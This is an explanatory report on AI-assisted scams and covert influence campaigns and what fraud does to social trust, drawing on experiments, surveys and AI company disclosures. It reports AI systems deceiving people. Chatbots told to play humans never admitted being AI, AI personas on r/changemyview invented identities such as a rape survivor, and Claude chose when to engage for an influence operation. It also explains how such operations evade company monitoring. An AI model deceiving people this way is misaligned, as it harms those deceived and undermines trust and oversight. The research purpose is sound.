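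Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger your savings. The study required people to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying. The human partners were not experienced criminals, and Gressel and colleagues think real scammers might do better. The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and get some people to do what it asks, but weak evidence that AI is better at this than human scammers.

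Asking the partner directly may not help. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instructions to play a human, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts. (The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may behave differently.)

### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing messages imitate legitimate ones to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Phishing is easier to test than romance-baiting because researchers can send a harmless email and count the clicks.

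*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of email among 101 people. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for those by an AI alone, and 56% for those by an AI with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. The study clearly shows that personalised AI emails get more clicks than ordinary scam emails, but it is too small to show that AI matches experts.

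Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a university that Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) identifies as TU Braunschweig in Germany. AI-personalised emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, which Czybik and colleagues describe as almost three times the rate for generic emails.

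However, the two groups in that comparison differed. Only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most generic emails went to employees without any. Some employees with public information also received generic emails, so comparing the two kinds of email within that group is fairer.

| Email | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, people with public information |
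|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | About 5% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | About 7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 24.2% | 24.2% |

On this comparison, AI personalisation made people 1.5 to 2 times as likely to click, rather than nearly 3 times. The generic-email figures in the last column are rough because each comes from only about 300 people.

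The human expert did far better than the AI, which conflicts with Heiding and colleagues' result. This may be partly because Czybik and colleagues used freely available models and did little to refine their method, to see what an attacker could do with modest effort. Their AI also handled detailed information badly. About 12% of people with little or moderate public information clicked, compared with about 6% of those with the most, perhaps because the emails to that group relied less on specific facts.

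But the expert spent seven minutes on each email, while the AI took 45 seconds and cost about three cents. If the expert's time is worth $20 an hour, each click costs about $9.60 with the human emails and 30 cents with the AI ones. AI can therefore make phishing much more profitable even if its emails are worse. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation raises the profits of large campaigns by up to 50 times.

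These click rates do not measure financial loss. The German employees had received training material on phishing a week before the emails began, which probably made them more careful. But the university had set its spam filter to let all the emails through, whereas a criminal's emails would have to get past it.

AI can also improve such filters. In Heiding and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model, correctly classified 97% of 381 emails and flagged no legitimate ones. In the model of replying to strangers, a filter this accurate could keep contact worthwhile even if scams became much more common.

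Slow scams are harder to catch because most of their messages are just friendly. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters on simulated conversations. One caught 98% of tax scams and 76% of online shopping scams, but none identified any romance-baiting conversation for a correct reason. Filters may therefore protect people better from strangers who ask for money immediately than from those who befriend them first.

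### Synthetic and cloned voices

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short openings of scam calls to 22 people. Human speakers recorded eight of them, and AI voices read the same scripts in the other eight. Listeners identified 37.5% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI.

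People don't normally do worse than chance unless something misleads them. Listeners relied on signs such as pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers reading from a script, so the result may depend on those four voices. It also had too few listeners to give a reliable error rate for the public.

Mistaking human voices for artificial ones can lead people to turn away genuine callers. Such errors also make Gallup's 12% hard to interpret, since many victims may be unable to tell whether the voice that deceived them was artificial.

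Bhatti and colleagues used generic voices, but a scammer posing as a relative needs a copy of that particular person's voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people recognised cloned voices as AI only about 60% of the time and mistook the clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. The second figure matters more for family emergency scams, because someone who believes she is hearing her son has little reason to suspect AI.

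Neither study tested whether listeners would send money. Bhatti and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI phone-calling system got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. Reported losses from distress scams are small, perhaps because criminals rarely use cloned voices, few people pay, or many victims who pay don't report it.

### Which parts of a scam become cheaper

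AI makes it easier for criminals to learn about targets, write to them in their own language, keep up a conversation and imitate a voice or face. It helps them much less with collecting and laundering the money.

If AI did all the work of the 87% in the Myanmar division, the gang could run the same number of scams with about 39 of the 300 staff. But to run ten times as many, it would need more senior staff to persuade victims to invest and more ways to move the proceeds, which limits how fast fraud can grow. Automation might also make gangs harder to catch, since software doesn't need a guarded compound that police can raid.

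By making conversation cheaper, AI could also make poorer people worth defrauding. Suppose that befriending a target takes $200 of labour and one target in 50 eventually pays. The gang must then take $10,000 from that victim to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $10 per target, it needs only $500. Gangs now drop people with little money early on, but they would have less reason to do so.

These numbers are only an illustration, and Gressel and colleagues found that human workers were still cheaper than AI at the time of their interviews. But as AI gets cheaper, romance-baiting could plausibly spread this way to people whom gangs used to ignore.

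### Who loses money

In Gottfried and colleagues' survey of Americans, 26% of adults under 30 had lost money to an online scam or attack at some point in their lives, compared with 15% of those 65 and over. Gallup found no difference between age groups in 2025. Yet 84% of Americans in Gottfried and colleagues' survey thought that adults aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall for an online scam, while 22% thought so of adults aged 30 and under.

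People aged 60 and over made 14% of the complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses. They lost about $112,000 on average, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, probably because they have more savings to lose.

Victimisation also varies by income, race and education. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 26% of people with lower incomes had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of those with higher incomes. The shares were 29% for Black adults, 25% for Hispanic adults, 22% for Asian adults and 18% for White adults. Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports that 7% of people without a bachelor's degree in Gallup's survey had fallen for a scam in 2025, compared with 4% of those with one.

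These differences are modest, and Gallup notes that demographics are generally a poor predictor of who becomes a victim. The same loss does more harm to a poorer household. Among affected households with incomes below $80,000, 58% described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship, compared with 46% of all affected households.

Part of the explanation may be that scammers exploit need. *Use of Generative AI in Scams* (Schneier, 2025) introduces the primer *Scam GPT*, which gives insecure work as an example of such a vulnerability. One woman in her 60s told Gallup that the people behind a fake job offer had "preyed on" her desperation for work. A couple was relying on food pantries when a fake job offer cost them $100.

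None of these sources breaks down AI-assisted scams by income or race. The income and racial differences in the surveys are for scams of all kinds, and nobody knows whether AI is widening or narrowing them.

### Families that check every message

A scam also affects people who didn't lose the money themselves. Of those who lived with the main victim, 65% told Gallup that the scam had harmed their own mental health or wellbeing. Of all adults, 44% said that a scammer had at some time deceived a relative outside their household. The hypothetical town of 1,000 people would have 60 victims in a single year and 440 people with such a relative, who might be affected indirectly.

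Gallup also interviewed 20 victims or members of their households at length. One man said that since a text message deceived his mother, she has shown her family every text that seems to come from a bank. If one arrives in the morning, she waits until he gets home from school in the afternoon. He worries that one day she won't ask. "It just stresses me out more," he said.

His mother checks with someone she knows before she acts, much as security experts recommend. This probably protects her, but it takes up her son's time and attention, and honest banks wait hours for a reply. Fraud makes her rely more on her family, whereas the Cynical Email Helper made people warier of their friends. Her case fits the possibility that people will turn to those they know as strangers become harder to verify.

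Other victims avoid unfamiliar sellers. After being cheated through a fraudulent advertisement on social media, a woman in her 50s found the necklace and earrings she wanted for her daughter's birthday on another site. She was too afraid to buy them, so the seller, who may well have been honest, lost a sale.

A few interviews can't show how common such reactions are, or whether people who become careful with messages also come to think worse of other people. Gallup also didn't link these reactions to AI in particular. But people can fear AI scams without knowing how often criminals use AI. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 68% of Americans expected AI to make online scams and attacks more common, and only 4% expected it to make them less common. A quarter of the adults in Gallup's survey often worried that someone they cared about would lose money to a scammer.

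## Panel and regional studies of what fraud does to trust

Researchers need to measure trust both before and after a fraud to find out whether it changes victims' opinion of people in general. A few studies do this, and they come closer than most AI experiments to testing link 3 of the chain, although most of the crimes they cover happened before criminals had chatbots.

### Why a single survey misleads

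Comparing fraud victims with other people at a single point in time can underestimate or overestimate how much fraud reduces trust. It can underestimate the effect because trusting people may be easier to defraud. Suppose 60 in 100 future victims say that most people can be trusted, compared with 50 in 100 other people, and being defrauded lowers the victims' figure to 50. A survey taken afterwards would find no difference between the groups, although one victim in ten had stopped trusting people. The comparison can also overestimate the effect, because people in a rough neighbourhood may trust strangers less and also suffer more crime. Victims there would then seem distrustful even if crime had no effect on them.

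A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions again later, can avoid both errors. Researchers compare the change in each victim's answers with the change among people who weren't victims. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a cautious temperament, but not the effect of events between the two surveys. Someone who loses a job may come to distrust people and may also be more likely to believe a fake job offer. Researchers would then mistake the effect of unemployment on trust for an effect of the fraud.

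Janssen, Oberwittler and Koeber (2020), in *Victimization and Its Consequences for Well-Being*, show how much the earlier measurement matters. They surveyed 2,928 residents of the German cities of Cologne and Essen in spring 2014 and again 18 months later. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far most people can be trusted, and reported any crimes they had suffered. Property crime included scams and being cheated in a purchase, as well as burglary, theft and damage. Violent crime included threats and harassment.

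| Crime between the two surveys | Trust before the crime, compared with non-victims (s.d.) | Change in trust afterwards, compared with non-victims (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| One property crime | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Several property crimes | −0.14* | +0.02 |
| One violent crime | −0.09 | −0.13* |
| Several violent crimes | −0.12 | −0.29* |

*\* Distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.*

At the second survey, people who had suffered several property crimes were about 0.12 standard deviations less trusting than similar people who had suffered none. They had already been 0.14 standard deviations less trusting before the crimes, so the crimes don't seem to have changed their trust. A researcher with only the second survey would probably have blamed the crimes for the gap. Here, less trusting people were more likely to become victims, though the reverse might be true for fraud alone.

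### Violence lowers trust more clearly than theft

Violent crime did lower trust, and repeated violence lowered it more. Janssen and colleagues also studied financial loss, severe illness and the death of a partner, which need not involve a culprit. None of these had a detectable effect on trust in other people, although financial loss and illness clearly made people less happy. So unhappiness alone probably doesn't explain why trust fell after violence. It may have fallen because another person meant to do harm, which is also true of fraud.

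The fall in trust after violence also seems to fade. People who had suffered repeated violence before the first survey started 0.29 standard deviations below non-victims, and this gap narrowed by 0.13 over the next 18 months. Part of the original gap probably existed before the violence. If that part was as large as the 0.12 in the table, the violence accounts for about 0.17, and roughly three quarters of that had disappeared by the second survey.

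*When does criminal victimization undermine generalized trust?* (2024) adds a second panel of 2,932 people from 2020 and 2021 to the one from 2014 and 2015. The study weights participants so that victims and non-victims have similar recorded characteristics, then compares their later trust, adjusting for their earlier trust. It found weak evidence that severe or repeated crimes do more damage. Violence and some kinds of repeated victimisation had stronger effects in the earlier panel, but not in the later one.

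The second panel therefore failed to replicate the most striking result in the table. It isn't decisive, because it took place during the pandemic, when people met fewer strangers and had other reasons to change their opinion of them. The effects of severe and repeated crimes are also hard to estimate. Few people suffer them, and those who do tend to differ from everyone else in many ways, which leaves few good comparisons. According to the study, this makes its estimates for these groups, and probably those of other researchers, less reliable. Janssen and colleagues report that *Negative Experiences and Trust* (Bauer, 2015) also found no substantial effect of victimisation on generalized trust.

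The German results are weaker evidence about fraud than they seem, because they combine it with other property crimes, such as stolen bicycles and broken letterboxes. The estimates in the table make it unlikely that property crime as a whole lowers trust by more than about 0.07 standard deviations, but fraud could have a larger effect. If one property-crime victim in ten had been defrauded, and trust fell by 0.3 standard deviations among these people but did not change among the rest, the average for all property-crime victims would fall by only 0.03, which the study could easily have missed.

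The panels also lost many people. Janssen and colleagues' analysis included fewer than half of the 6,565 people who answered the first survey in 2014, and those who remained were slightly more trusting to begin with. If the people most affected by crime were the most likely to drop out, the true effects are larger than the estimates.

### Two years of lower trust in China

The best evidence on fraud itself comes from China. In *Trust No More?* (2025), Xia, Xu and colleagues used 2012 to 2020 data from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that follows the same families over time. Fraud victims had significantly lower generalized trust for up to two years, after which it tended to recover.

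"Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The result is good evidence that trust was lower after fraud, but the fall could still be quite small, because the study covered 21,803 people and a sample that large can reveal small effects. If a tenth of them had been victims and about half of everyone trusted others, a simple comparison of this size would usually detect a fall of around three percentage points in the share who trust.

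Xia and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how an event changes the odds of giving one answer instead of another. Odds are easy to misread. If 50% of people trust others and fraud cuts the odds by 20%, the share falls to about 44%, not to 30% or 40%. The model controlled for demographic and socio-economic factors, so it doesn't simply compare poor victims with rich non-victims, but it can't remove differences that no survey records, such as how readily someone believes a stranger. The true fall is larger than the estimate if credulous people are both more trusting and easier to defraud, and smaller if victims were already warier than other people, as they were in Germany.

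The timing of the recovery is also approximate, because the survey takes place about every two years. The data would look much the same whether trust returned to normal after six months or 20 months, which is why Xia and colleagues call for more frequent surveys. Some effect may also remain after it is too small to detect. Robbins's caution about countries with a Confucian tradition applies here too, since "most people" may have made some respondents think of people they know.

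The Chinese and German findings don't contradict each other, because a moderate effect of fraud could appear in a large study that isolates fraud but not in a smaller one that mixes it with theft. Finding no effect in a large panel of fraud victims would be stronger evidence against one.

### What victims say about betrayal

Most studies of fraud victims have no measurements from before the fraud. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies of fraud's psychological effects and list only one, by Xia and colleagues, as a longitudinal survey. The rest are mainly interviews and surveys taken at one time. They link fraud to anxiety, depression, shame, suspicion and family conflict. But lonely or depressed people may be easier to defraud, so some of these problems could have existed before the fraud.

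In the reviewed studies, victims' distress was more closely linked to betrayal and emotional manipulation than to the amount of money lost. This fits the German finding that financial loss alone doesn't lower trust. It also suggests that a romance-baiting scam could damage trust more than a stolen card number, even if the victim loses the same sum.

Bai and colleagues conclude that fraud causes "lasting trust erosion", but their evidence that the erosion lasts is weak. The one study that followed generalized trust over several years found that it recovered. Their call for more research on how victims recover is better justified, because victims can stay anxious or ashamed long after their trust in strangers has returned to normal.

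Shame might protect victims' trust in other people to some extent, though nobody seems to have tested this. Many victims blame themselves, and someone who thinks they were foolish has less reason to conclude that everyone is dishonest.

### When the scammer pretends to be the government

Fraudsters who pose as officials could lower trust in the agency they claim to represent. In *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration*, a paper on the agency that pays state pensions, DeLiema, Robb and Wendel expected that Americans who had lost money to impostors would trust the agency less than other people do. They also expected victims to have less confidence in the federal government and to doubt more of the messages they received.

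Contrary to expectation, victims of impostor scams trusted the agency and the government about as much as non-victims did, and were no more likely to reject genuine messages in a test. Past fraud was linked to trust in online transactions on some measures, but the results were inconsistent. The researchers asked about trust at the start and fraud at the end, so the questions about fraud were unlikely to affect the answers about trust.

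The comparison measured trust at only one point in time, so victims might have trusted the agency more than other people before the scam and then fallen to the same level. Nearly everyone in the samples had also received fraudulent messages, whether or not they had lost money. If years of such contact had made the whole population warier, comparing victims with non-victims would not reveal the change. The study can show only that losing money adds little to any distrust caused by being targeted.

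DeLiema and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of training. Some participants read tips for checking emails and websites, some read the tips and practised on simulated messages, and others read unrelated material or a text about why trust in government matters. The practice helped people recognise fakes and, to a lesser extent, genuine messages. Two to three weeks later, their ability to recognise fakes had declined, but the improvement with genuine messages had largely lasted.

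The results of the email training are more encouraging than those of the lessons on AI images, which may have made people reject more real pictures. An email has features that are hard to forge, such as the address of the site it links to, so training people to check where a message came from may improve their judgement without spreading suspicion. The email training helped previous victims no more than anyone else.

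### Distrust among people who had lost nothing

The strongest evidence for an indirect effect comes from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which did not involve AI. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, paid earlier investors with money from later ones until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied what other investors did afterwards.

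The researchers measured exposure to Madoff's fraud by place. They used a list of his clients released by a court, with 10,276 names at 5,907 addresses, to count the victims in each American ZIP code and state. They then tracked the money that clients kept with 3,951 investment advisers, excluding firms that had allegedly invested with Madoff. They compared the growth of advisers' assets rather than their level. For example, if the assets of advisers near victims grew by 5% while those of other advisers grew by 12%, the estimate would be that exposure lowered growth by about seven percentage points.

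The actual estimate was close to that, with advisers whose offices were near victims managing about 6.7% less after the fraud than they otherwise would have. Gurun and colleagues estimated that withdrawals across all advisers totalled about $363 billion. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of this, so other investors withdrew roughly $20 for every dollar that Madoff's victims lost.

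At least 27% of the money went into bank accounts, and deposits at branches in ZIP codes with more victims rose by about 4%. Advisers in the affected regions were over 40% more likely to close. Closures were rare, at about 3% of all advisers over two years, so this is roughly one extra closure per 100 firms. Most of those firms had presumably done nothing wrong. They are a real example of the honest strangers who, in the argument about easy deception, meet more suspicion because of what someone else did.

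Two patterns suggest that distrust spread between people who knew each other. Madoff had found many of his clients through his own Jewish community, and withdrawals were largest in areas with large Jewish populations. The effect on bank deposits also faded within about ten miles. National news of the scandal was available everywhere, so it would not produce such a local effect by itself. But nobody observed people's conversations about the fraud, and local newspapers may have covered it more heavily where more victims lived.

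The financial crisis, which was at its height when the scheme collapsed, could also explain the effect. Madoff's victims were older and wealthier than average, and people like them might have moved money to banks anyway. Gurun and colleagues compared advisers within the same state and year and allowed for changes in house prices. The result held when they matched areas on wealth, age and religion. Exposed and unexposed areas had also followed similar trends until the fraud came to light. These checks make it unlikely that the crisis explains most of the effect, although the $363 billion total depends on more assumptions than the local comparisons.

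But someone could withdraw her money because she had decided that investment advisers were riskier than she had thought, and still believe that most people are honest. Trust did play a part, since advisers who also offered financial planning, and so had closer relationships with clients, had less money withdrawn. Gurun and colleagues also found in survey data that confidence in the criminal justice system fell more in exposed areas, but only among people with a college education or higher incomes. Neither result concerns trust in strangers. If the news did spread by word of mouth, people were trusting their friends' accounts while they lost trust in advisers.

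### Why opinions may recover before behaviour does

Gurun and colleagues found no sign that the withdrawn money had come back even four years later, whereas the study in China found recovery within about two years. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things and there is a good reason why behaviour might take longer to recover.

A fraud victim in China would still deal with strangers when buying vegetables, asking for directions or working with new colleagues. Most of these encounters would go well, and each would be a little evidence that people in general can be trusted. An investor who has moved her savings to a bank gets no such evidence about advisers and has no pressing reason to reconsider. She is like the people in the reply model who ignore every message and so can't find out that most senders are honest.

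*Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (2026) reports an online experiment in China in which information that others were untrustworthy lowered generalized trust more than positive information raised it. This is direct evidence that people can lose trust in others because of what they read, even if no one has deceived them. Recovery may therefore take several good experiences for each bad one. Most people probably have enough of these in daily life, but someone who lives alone and deals with strangers mainly online might not.

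A survey that asks only whether most people can be trusted could therefore show a full recovery in trust while people still avoid the kind of contact that led to the fraud. That avoidance is what harms honest advisers and online sellers.

### Whether distrust runs through institutions

Crime might lower trust in strangers because people conclude that others are dishonest, or because they conclude that the authorities won't protect them. If the second explanation is right, catching criminals and compensating victims could preserve trust even when fraud is common.

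Lo Iacono (2019), in *Law-breaking, fairness, and generalized trust*, looked for the second route, through trust in institutions, in a 2010 survey of 23,042 people in 122 European regions. People in regions with more homicides trusted others less, and differences in trust in parliament, political parties and the legal system accounted for most of that link. They did not account for the link between property crime (robbery and vehicle theft) and trust in others.

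Lo Iacono's findings are weak evidence that fraud, as a property crime, makes people doubt each other directly. Lo Iacono didn't measure fraud and makes no claim about cause and effect, since low trust might itself lead to more crime in a region. Fraud can also reveal that a regulator ignored warnings, which car theft rarely does. In the Madoff case, an outside investigator had given the Securities and Exchange Commission evidence of the fraud from 2000 onwards, and some victims told the court that the government had failed them. Fraud probably damages trust in institutions most when an institution had a visible chance to stop it.

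### What carries over to AI fraud

These studies measure the effects of frauds that people committed largely by hand. AI fraud could have different effects because there may be much more of it, the scammer may sound like a relative, and the victim may not know whether a human was on the other end.

More frequent fraud would matter most if people didn't have time to recover. If trust takes two years to return, someone defrauded once a decade spends about a fifth of the time with lowered trust, while someone defrauded every two years never fully recovers. In the German data, several property crimes lowered trust no more than one did, which is a mild reason to doubt this, but the data don't show what repeated fraud would do.

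It is harder to say whether more fraud would also make bystanders more distrustful. Madoff's fraud was a single enormous scandal whose victims lived near and knew each other. AI scams would more often produce many separate losses, and Bai and colleagues found that shame leads victims to hide what happened, which keeps distrust from spreading through their friends. But people who hear repeated warnings in the news don't need to know a victim to become distrustful, as the experiments on deepfake warnings showed.

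The study of fake officials is the closest parallel to impersonation. Victims in that study trusted the real agency no less than other people did, which is at least consistent with people distinguishing between an impostor and whoever the impostor pretended to be. A man who sends bail money to a clone of his daughter's voice will presumably blame the criminal, and may trust her as much as ever but stop trusting phone calls. Madoff is a worse parallel because he really was the respected member of the community that his clients took him for. His victims had good reason to wonder about other people like him, whereas the father has learned nothing bad about his family.

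But family members who still trust each other can find it harder to reach each other. If the daughter does call from a police station one day, her father may hang up. Neither the survey question about "most people" nor a question about trust in relatives would record this, because father and daughter still believe each other to be honest.

The third difference could work in either direction. Financial loss alone didn't lower trust in Germany, so a victim who sees an AI scam as a technical hazard might not think less of other people. The same could be true of someone who learns that the friend who betrayed her was a program. She might feel less betrayed because no person had spent weeks pretending to like her, or more humiliated because the friend never existed. She could also blame the person who set the program to work just as much as she would have blamed a human friend.

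Doubt about who is human could also lead scam victims to distrust honest strangers. The victim of an ordinary romance scam knows that one person lied to her, but if she can't tell people from software, she has reason to doubt everyone she meets online. None of these studies compares victims who believed a human had deceived them with victims who believed a machine had, so which group loses more trust, and by how much, is unknown.

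## Covert AI campaigns and bots observed online

Unlike most fraud victims, people who encounter a covert political campaign may never learn that anyone deceived them. Much of the evidence on how these campaigns use AI comes from AI companies, which can read the operators' prompts.

### A fake research centre and seven fake journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The company banned the accounts behind both.

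*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators set up a fake research organisation and recruited local people, who apparently worked for it in good faith. These people, not AI, seem to have produced much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

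The story that spread furthest began with an email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews around the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The fake email therefore created a new occasion for old hostility between Poles and Ukrainians, though a person could have written it without AI.

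The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI seems to have helped the Iranian operation more than the Russian one, where it mostly saved office work.

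Editors who learn that they published work by an invented journalist will probably check the next unknown freelancer more carefully. Honest newcomers would then suffer for the deception, as they probably did on Freelancer.com.

### How far the campaigns spread

AI companies often rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a campaign rated 1 stays within one community or platform, while a 6 triggers a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. None of the five campaigns in that article scored above 2.

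More recent campaigns have scored higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its model Claude and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists three of them alongside OpenAI's October cases.

| Campaign | What operators used AI for | Where the material went | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin America | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | Peruvian and Polish press, a European politician | 5 |
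| Iranian, articles | Polishing articles, pitching to editors | About a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian, comments | Writing social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Russian, Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts, local news outlets | 4 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 |
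| Election platform, Malaysia | Running about 1,000 fake accounts, fake news, false dossiers | Its own sites and accounts | 2 |

The campaigns that reached many people did so through a newspaper or radio station that already had an audience. OpenAI found the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Anthropic also found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that campaigns reached the most people through state media. This supports the argument that people's limited attention protects them from large volumes of propaganda, since using AI to write 8,913 articles in about 20 languages doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

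However, the reach may be low partly because the companies intervened. Anthropic shut down several operations, including the French one, before they had time to build an audience.

The ratings also don't measure trust, and a high rating doesn't mean that a campaign changed anyone's mind. The Russian operation reached level 5 because a politician responded to it, who may already have held the same views. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

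Operators' own accounts of their success are even less reliable, because operators have superiors or clients to impress. The Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for a senior official's account, but the platform was designed to produce artificial views. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister.

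### How common AI manipulation is

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that AI manipulation was widespread. They cite an analysis of content flagged as misleading, which classed about 1% of it as AI-generated. The company disclosures from later in 2026 can't be used to update that figure because they count operations rather than measure the share of content that is AI-generated.

The 1% is good evidence that AI had not taken over the production of misleading content, but it is weaker evidence of how often AI plays some part. The Peruvian story would probably count as human-made, because the journalists who covered it were people. An article that ChatGPT polished for an invented journalist might contain no false statement to flag. Like the FBI's 2%, the figure also leaves out AI use that nobody recognised.

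### What disclosures by AI companies can miss

A company can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it on private computers does not appear in any company's disclosures.

The companies also catch some kinds of operators more easily than others. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. More careful operators would be harder to find. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from an outside investigative group, which suggests that its own monitoring can miss a campaign that broadcasts every day. Anthropic says it picks notable and novel cases for publication, so the published cases don't represent ordinary misuse.

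If two companies published full lists, researchers could estimate how many campaigns both had missed. Suppose one company finds 30 campaigns, the other finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The first company has found half of the second company's 20, so it may have found about half of all campaigns, which implies a total of 60. The two lists together contain 40, so both companies would have missed about 20. But the companies share intelligence, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out any operator who uses neither company's models.

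Deceptions that reach few people can still matter. Anthropic describes a case in which someone cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. This would probably rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale, since it may have involved only a handful of people. But a message from a friend could now be a trap for those people, and dissidents who can't trust each other's messages will find it hard to organise.

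The disclosures also provide little evidence of what would have happened without AI. OpenAI says that the two October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Finally, companies have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and in showing that misuse of their products does limited harm. Outside researchers can check the published articles and accounts, but usually not the conversations with the AI.

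### How a false consensus could form

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about groups of AI personas that would work together towards a common goal, adjust to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Each persona would keep a stable identity and remember earlier conversations. Such a group could make a fringe opinion look like the view of a whole community.

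This could work because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a resident has no idea whether closing her street to cars is wise, and thinks each neighbour judges such questions correctly 60% of the time. A neighbour in favour multiplies the odds that the plan is wise by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Ten neighbours in favour who made up their minds separately would raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1. If one person runs all ten accounts and the resident doesn't realise it, she counts one opinion ten times. The odds should rise to 1.5 to 1 at most, and not at all if that person would promote the plan regardless of its merits.

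A false consensus can also silence people. Suppose six real neighbours post in favour of the plan and 14 post against it, so 30% of the comments support it. Twenty personas posting in favour raise that share to 65%. If half of the real opponents then feel outnumbered and delete their comments, the share rises to 79% without anyone having changed their mind.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier research suggesting that bots with only a weak influence can spread messages further, because they don't alienate their followers.

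Fake crowds online could reduce trust whether or not people believe they are real. Residents who are fooled may think their neighbours are more hostile than they are, much as American partisans misjudged each other's views on the environment. Others who have heard about fake crowds may dismiss real neighbours as bots. Officials could exploit this doubt by calling a genuine protest fake, which would extend the liar's dividend from recordings to opinions.

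Some parts of this have already happened. The Malaysian platform gave its accounts a warm-up period to make them look real, and targeted voters by race, religion and attitudes to royalty in all 222 constituencies. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the network's material. The agency also rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, as the theory of a split public predicts. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude decided how and when to engage on social media.

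The disclosures don't show a group of personas that ran for long without human operators or changed what a community believed about its own members. The Malaysian and French networks came closest in scale, but neither showed signs of spreading beyond its own accounts. The tools for creating a false consensus exist, but evidence that a false consensus has worked on real people is missing.

### AI comments on r/changemyview

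The best-known case of covert AI personas in a real community was an academic experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on the forum, without the consent of the people who replied.

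Some comments answered only the post. For others, a second AI model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their past posts. The accounts also made up personal experiences. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required commenters to disclose AI-generated text, but these accounts didn't.

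The researchers told the moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the members in late April 2025. Many members were furious. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to prevent publication. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

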